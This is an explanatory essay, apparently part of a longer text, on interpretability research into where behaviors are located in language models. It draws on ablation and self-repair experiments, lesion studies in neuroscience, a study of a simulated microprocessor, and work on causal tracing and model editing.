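| Vary the dose on expert prompts | The beginner value raises definitions from 20% to 55%, an opposite push lowers them to 19%, and a random push of the same size gives 21% | The feature is probably relevant |
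| Remove the feature at the last token and at the words "I'm a beginner" | Definitions fall from 70% to 31%, compared with 68% for random directions | These two places cover for each other |
| Remove it at the last token and freeze ten heads that compensated | Definitions fall from 69% to 68% | These heads repair very little |

Removing the feature only at the words "I'm a beginner" lowers the figure to 66%. Removing one copy at a time therefore lowers it by 1 and 4 points, and removing both lowers it by 39. The last token's copy adds 35 points when the other copy is missing (66 − 31) and 1 point when the other copy is present (70 − 69). Its Shapley value is the average of these, 18 points. The other copy's Shapley value is 21 points, and the two add up to 39.

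The model still defines terms more often for these beginners than for experts (31% against 20%), so some of the effect is unexplained. With both known copies removed, the researcher scans 20 more heads and finds one whose removal lowers the 31% to 22%, although removing that head from the intact model has no effect. The original null result therefore showed only that the model can do without the copy at the last token on prompts like these.

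Other patterns of results would support different conclusions:

| Pattern of results | Most reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The feature's value did not change | The experiment did not test the feature |
| The value changed, but the positive control failed | The place or the measure may be unsuitable, so the result is inconclusive |
| Only doses outside the natural range have an effect | The direction can control the behavior, but the model may not normally use it |
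| Adding the feature works, but removing it does not | Another carrier or a backup can support the behavior |
| Removing the feature works, but adding it does not | The feature needs something else that is missing from the other prompts |
| Only joint removal has a large effect, and freezing later components changes nothing | Several carriers were probably already active |
| Removal has a large effect only when later components are frozen | Self-repair was hiding the effect |
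| Joint removal does no more damage than a matched random removal | The damage is not specific to the feature |
| One direction for a concept has no effect, but another does | The null result was about the direction, not the concept |
| The controls work, every effect is too small to matter, and further searches find no other carriers | The feature is probably irrelevant in the contexts tested |

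## What it means for a behavior to have a location

In the example about beginners and experts, two token positions carried the same feature, and one more head had an effect only after both copies were removed. One could locate the habit of defining terms at those two positions, in that head, or in whatever later part of the model produces the definitions. All three claims can be true because they are answers to different questions.

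### Four claims about location

Researchers who say that a behavior is "in" some part of a model may mean that they can read the relevant information there, that intervening there changes the behavior, that it is the best place to edit the model permanently, or that the computation happens there.

A small made-up network shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. The network receives two numbers, p and q, and outputs which is larger. Stage 1 stores p and q, and stage 2 computes the difference d = p − q. Stage 3 copies d into a slot that no other part reads. Stage 4 reads the original d and outputs "first" if d is above a threshold of 0, and "second" otherwise. Another part of the network reads the original d when someone asks how far apart the numbers are.

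Suppose p is 7 and q is 4, so d is 3 and the network answers "first":

| Claim | Where it holds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read which number is larger | Stages 1, 2 and 3 | A linear probe can subtract q from p at stage 1, before the network does |
| Intervening changes the answer | Stages 1, 2 and 4 | Setting p to 2, d to −2 or the threshold to 5 gives "second", but changing the copy does nothing |
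| Best place to make the network say "first" only for leads above 10 | Stage 4 | Raising the threshold works, while changing the subtraction would also spoil the answers about how far apart the numbers are |
| The comparison happens | Stages 2 and 4 | Stage 1 only stores the numbers, and stage 3 only copies the difference |

Steering the copy in stage 3 gives a null result because the answer doesn't depend on the copy. A researcher who found the copy with a probe might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the difference between the numbers. The best place to edit also depends on the aim. Stage 1 would be a better place to make the network treat the first number as a count of dozens.

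### Locating damage and locating a function

Neurologists met this problem when they tried to find speech in the brain. In 1874 John Hughlings Jackson argued that extensive damage to a region on the left side of the brain usually destroyed speech, while equally extensive damage to the matching region on the right did not affect it at all. He believed the damage that destroyed speech most often included the back of the left third frontal convolution, part of what is now called Broca's area. But he refused to place speech there, because locating the damage that destroys speech and locating speech are "two different things". Similarly, destroying stage 1 of the number-comparing network would end all comparisons, although stage 1 doesn't compare anything.

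Others doubted that the brain has specialized areas at all. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) traces the dispute to the early nineteenth century, when Franz Joseph Gall assigned 27 mental faculties to separate "cerebral organs" and Marie Jean Pierre Flourens replied that every area contributes to every function. Karl Lashley's maze experiments led him closer to Flourens's view. He concluded that, at least for complex learning, how much cortex a rat lost mattered more than which part it lost.

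The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that rats use several senses in a maze, so a larger lesion may remove more of them. Suppose five areas each handle one kind of cue, and losing any one adds 10 errors. Destroying any two areas then adds 20 errors and any three adds 30, so only the amount of damage seems to matter, even though each area has a different function. Testing one kind of cue at a time would reveal those functions. Lashley later found that rats that were already blind still lost the maze habit when he damaged their visual cortex, so losing sight can't be the whole explanation. But Hunter's point also applies to language models, because ablations of specialized components can look interchangeable if researchers measure only average accuracy on a broad set of tasks.

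### When damage has distant effects

Researchers who draw inferences from brain damage usually assume that the undamaged parts keep working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. The assumption follows from the view that the mind consists of modules that work without access to each other's information. If brain areas constantly influence one another, damage to one will change what the others do.

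Farah reinterpreted deficits in knowledge of living things, visual attention and face recognition without the locality assumption. Some patients, for example, lose much of what they know about living things but little of what they know about objects. On the locality assumption, this suggests that the brain stores knowledge of living things separately. Without it, damage to visual knowledge could be enough to explain the deficit. People know animals largely by how they look, and their other knowledge about animals may depend on that visual knowledge.

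She proposed that researchers treat the mind as graded, distributed and interactive instead. One reply, *Local Representations Without the Locality Assumption* (1994), agreed that researchers should drop the locality assumption but denied that they had to replace it with distributed representations. For instance, a network could have a single unit for each familiar person and still let the units excite and inhibit each other, so that damaging one unit changes the activity of the rest. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, complained that she had not defined the issues rigorously enough for anyone to evaluate her conclusion, though they did not dispute it.

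Self-repair violates the locality assumption in language models, but researchers can freeze the later components at their normal outputs, which neuropsychologists like Farah cannot do in a brain. The assumption then holds for those components by construction.

In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to the network that links the thalamus and the cortex, and tracked where else activity fell. Because of these distant effects, every standard way of inferring function from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

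Damage can even restore a behavior. In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats that had lost visual cortex on one side of the brain ignored half of their visual field. They began to respond there again when he damaged the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain. Young and colleagues reproduced such paradoxical effects in models of how animals orient toward a target.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a colliculus receives 4 units of input from the eyes, 3 from the cortex and −3 from the opposite colliculus, which inhibits it. The cat responds if the total is at least 3:

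| Damage | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 | Yes |
| Cortex | 4 − 3 = 1 | No |
| Opposite colliculus | 4 + 3 = 7 | Yes |
| Both | 4 | Yes |

The cortex here only offsets the inhibition, although the cortical lesion alone would suggest that the cortex does the orienting. The joint-removal interaction score is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, the same as for two components on a shared path. But removing both components on a shared path would not bring the behavior back, so researchers need to look at the separate results as well as the score to tell the two cases apart.

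Young and colleagues still used lesion effects to work out which structures contributed to which functions in a simple network that could lose and regain orienting, but only within a formal framework that included the connections. They considered knowledge of the connections necessary but not sufficient. Researchers have that knowledge for any language model whose weights they can inspect, so they start from a better position than most neuroscientists.

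### One transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesions on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

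| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

No transistor is specialized for a game, so it would be wrong to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Presumably, only one game fails when it needs a circuit during startup that the other two do not. The lesions correctly identified what each game needed under those conditions, but they did not show the transistor's function. Han and colleagues' "language" neurons may be mislabeled in a similar way, since most of the language tasks depended on singular and plural forms.

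The 1,565 null results are also weak evidence that those transistors are irrelevant. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on rather than removing it, which would change nothing if the transistor was already on whenever it mattered. Transistors that a game needs only after the first frame would also look irrelevant.

Recording from the chip was misleading in a different way, because the switching of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen even though none of them directly controlled it.

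The study is a good argument against naming a component after the task that fails without it, but it does not show that lesions are useless. Jonas and Kording deliberately used standard methods naively, disabled only one transistor at a time, and could not choose which instructions the chip ran. They note that they would have learned more from the lesions if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. A chip also has much less redundancy than a brain, so the study provides little evidence about how often backups cause null results.

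### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact helps to change that fact. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

They used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to locate each fact. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the normal outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at one token and measured how much of the lost probability came back. For example, if the probability of "Seattle" rose to 0.462, the tracing effect would be (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

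Next, they edited the model to give a false answer. Their main method, ROME, changes the weights of a single MLP layer. They applied it separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved.

If facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all the edits, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

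ROME left little variation to explain, because its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This ceiling can't account for the whole result, because Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. The main finding also held for a second model, a second dataset and a method that located facts by setting activations to zero.

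Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, because later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and they leave it for others to test. They also point out that causal tracing did help show that early and middle MLP layers matter at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens.

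The success or failure of an edit therefore does not show whether the model stored the fact in the edited layer. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters, so they do not show that locating a behavior never helps to change it. Choosing heads by patching did help in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' steering experiments, which changed a model only temporarily, so the usefulness of a location may depend on how researchers found it.

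### Locations with more than one carrier

When several carriers support a behavior, its location may be a set of components. Researchers then have to say whether they mean a set that can produce the behavior or a set whose removal stops it. Take the earlier rule

y = (a AND b) OR c

The smallest sets of components that can produce y are {a, b} and {c}. The smallest sets whose removal stops it are {a, c} and {b, c}. All four sets are correct answers to "Where is y?", two for producing y and two for stopping it, and no component appears in all of them. Reporting all four avoids having to choose one component as the location.

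A behavior's location is sometimes better described as a subspace, as when many neurons write along the same direction. The same applies to feature splitting. According to Hu and colleagues, separately trained autoencoders can divide a model's activations into different features that still occupy much the same subspace. A null result for one of those features may then reflect how that autoencoder divided the subspace more than it reflects the model itself.

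A pathway is a better description when the order of operations matters. When the model completes the sentence about John giving a drink to Mary, some heads influence which name the name movers copy, and later components adjust the result. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that such algorithms can stay fairly consistent through training and across model sizes while the components that carry them out change. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction using a cash register, which can add by the same steps whether it is mechanical or electronic. Finding the steps is therefore a different task from finding the parts that carry them out.

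A behavior may also have no location at the chosen level of detail. Ozkirli and colleagues imagine an animal with 60 on/off neurons that lifts its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. No group of fewer than 60 neurons reveals the color. One rule that would work this way is to lift the right limb whenever an odd number of neurons are active. If the patterns are otherwise random, an experimenter who read 59 neurons would learn nothing about the color, yet flipping any one neuron would change which limb moves. The only sensible location for this rule is all 60 neurons together. Redundant copies show the opposite pattern, since each copy reveals the information but removing any one changes nothing.

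Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information without it. For example, researchers could still decode task information from the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons individually selective for it. A researcher who starts with a population pattern should check whether a few neurons or a small circuit can explain the behavior.

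Hu and colleagues' other principles help separate claims about location. Besides distinguishing information that can be decoded from information the model uses, they distinguish whether a component affects a behavior from which operation it performs. Once researchers know the operations, they still have to work out how those operations depend on each other and which parts of the explanation hold in other conditions or models. Each of these conclusions also depends on how the researchers measured the system. Hu and colleagues do not test these principles on a new case or give a rule for deciding when one level of description is good enough, but they do say that researchers need not search every possible level.

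### Local operations and distributed behaviors

Localists have the strongest case when they assign operations, rather than whole behaviors, to parts of a system. Genon and colleagues point out that researchers have linked the hippocampus to many kinds of memory and to navigation, imagination and creative thinking. They suggest that a single operation could contribute to all of these, with the resulting behavior depending on which other areas are active. On this view, each area has a specialized job, but every behavior can require many areas. MT, for example, supplies motion signals that other areas have to turn into eye movements.

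A specialized system does not have to be in one place. *From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies by arguing that they have mainly helped to separate the mind's functions, not to find an area for each one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who popularized the idea that the mind has modules, also did not require each module to occupy a bounded part of the brain.

The distributed view is most convincing when it challenges the assumption that a brain area always performs the same operation. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (de Wit and Matheson, 2022) describes a study in which people watched videos while looking for either humans or vehicles. Responses in almost every region of the cortex shifted toward whatever they were looking for. In another study, sighted people spent five days blindfolded while they learned braille. Magnetic stimulation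 then showed that their "visual" cortex contributed to touch. De Wit and Matheson add that dividing the brain more finely reduces this variety of uses but does not eliminate it, and that even the boundaries between functional parts can shift with the task. They conclude that no description of what a brain part computes can hold in every context.

That conclusion goes further than De Wit and Matheson's evidence. An area can respond to different things while performing the same operation, just as an adder can add scores in one game and positions in another. They also accept that damage to early visual areas causes predictable blind spots. But their argument has some support in language models. Shafran and Geva found that the directions that best promoted a concept in different contexts were nearly orthogonal in early layers.

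If an attention head copies names, researchers should be able to predict which unfamiliar prompts its removal will harm, including prompts unrelated to the task on which they found it. If they need a new description of the head for every kind of prompt, the head is probably the wrong unit of analysis. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small partly pass this test, because they also copy names in some ordinary text. A broad behavior such as refusal involves recognizing a request, choosing a response and writing it, so researchers are more likely to find locations for some of these operations than one location for the whole behavior.
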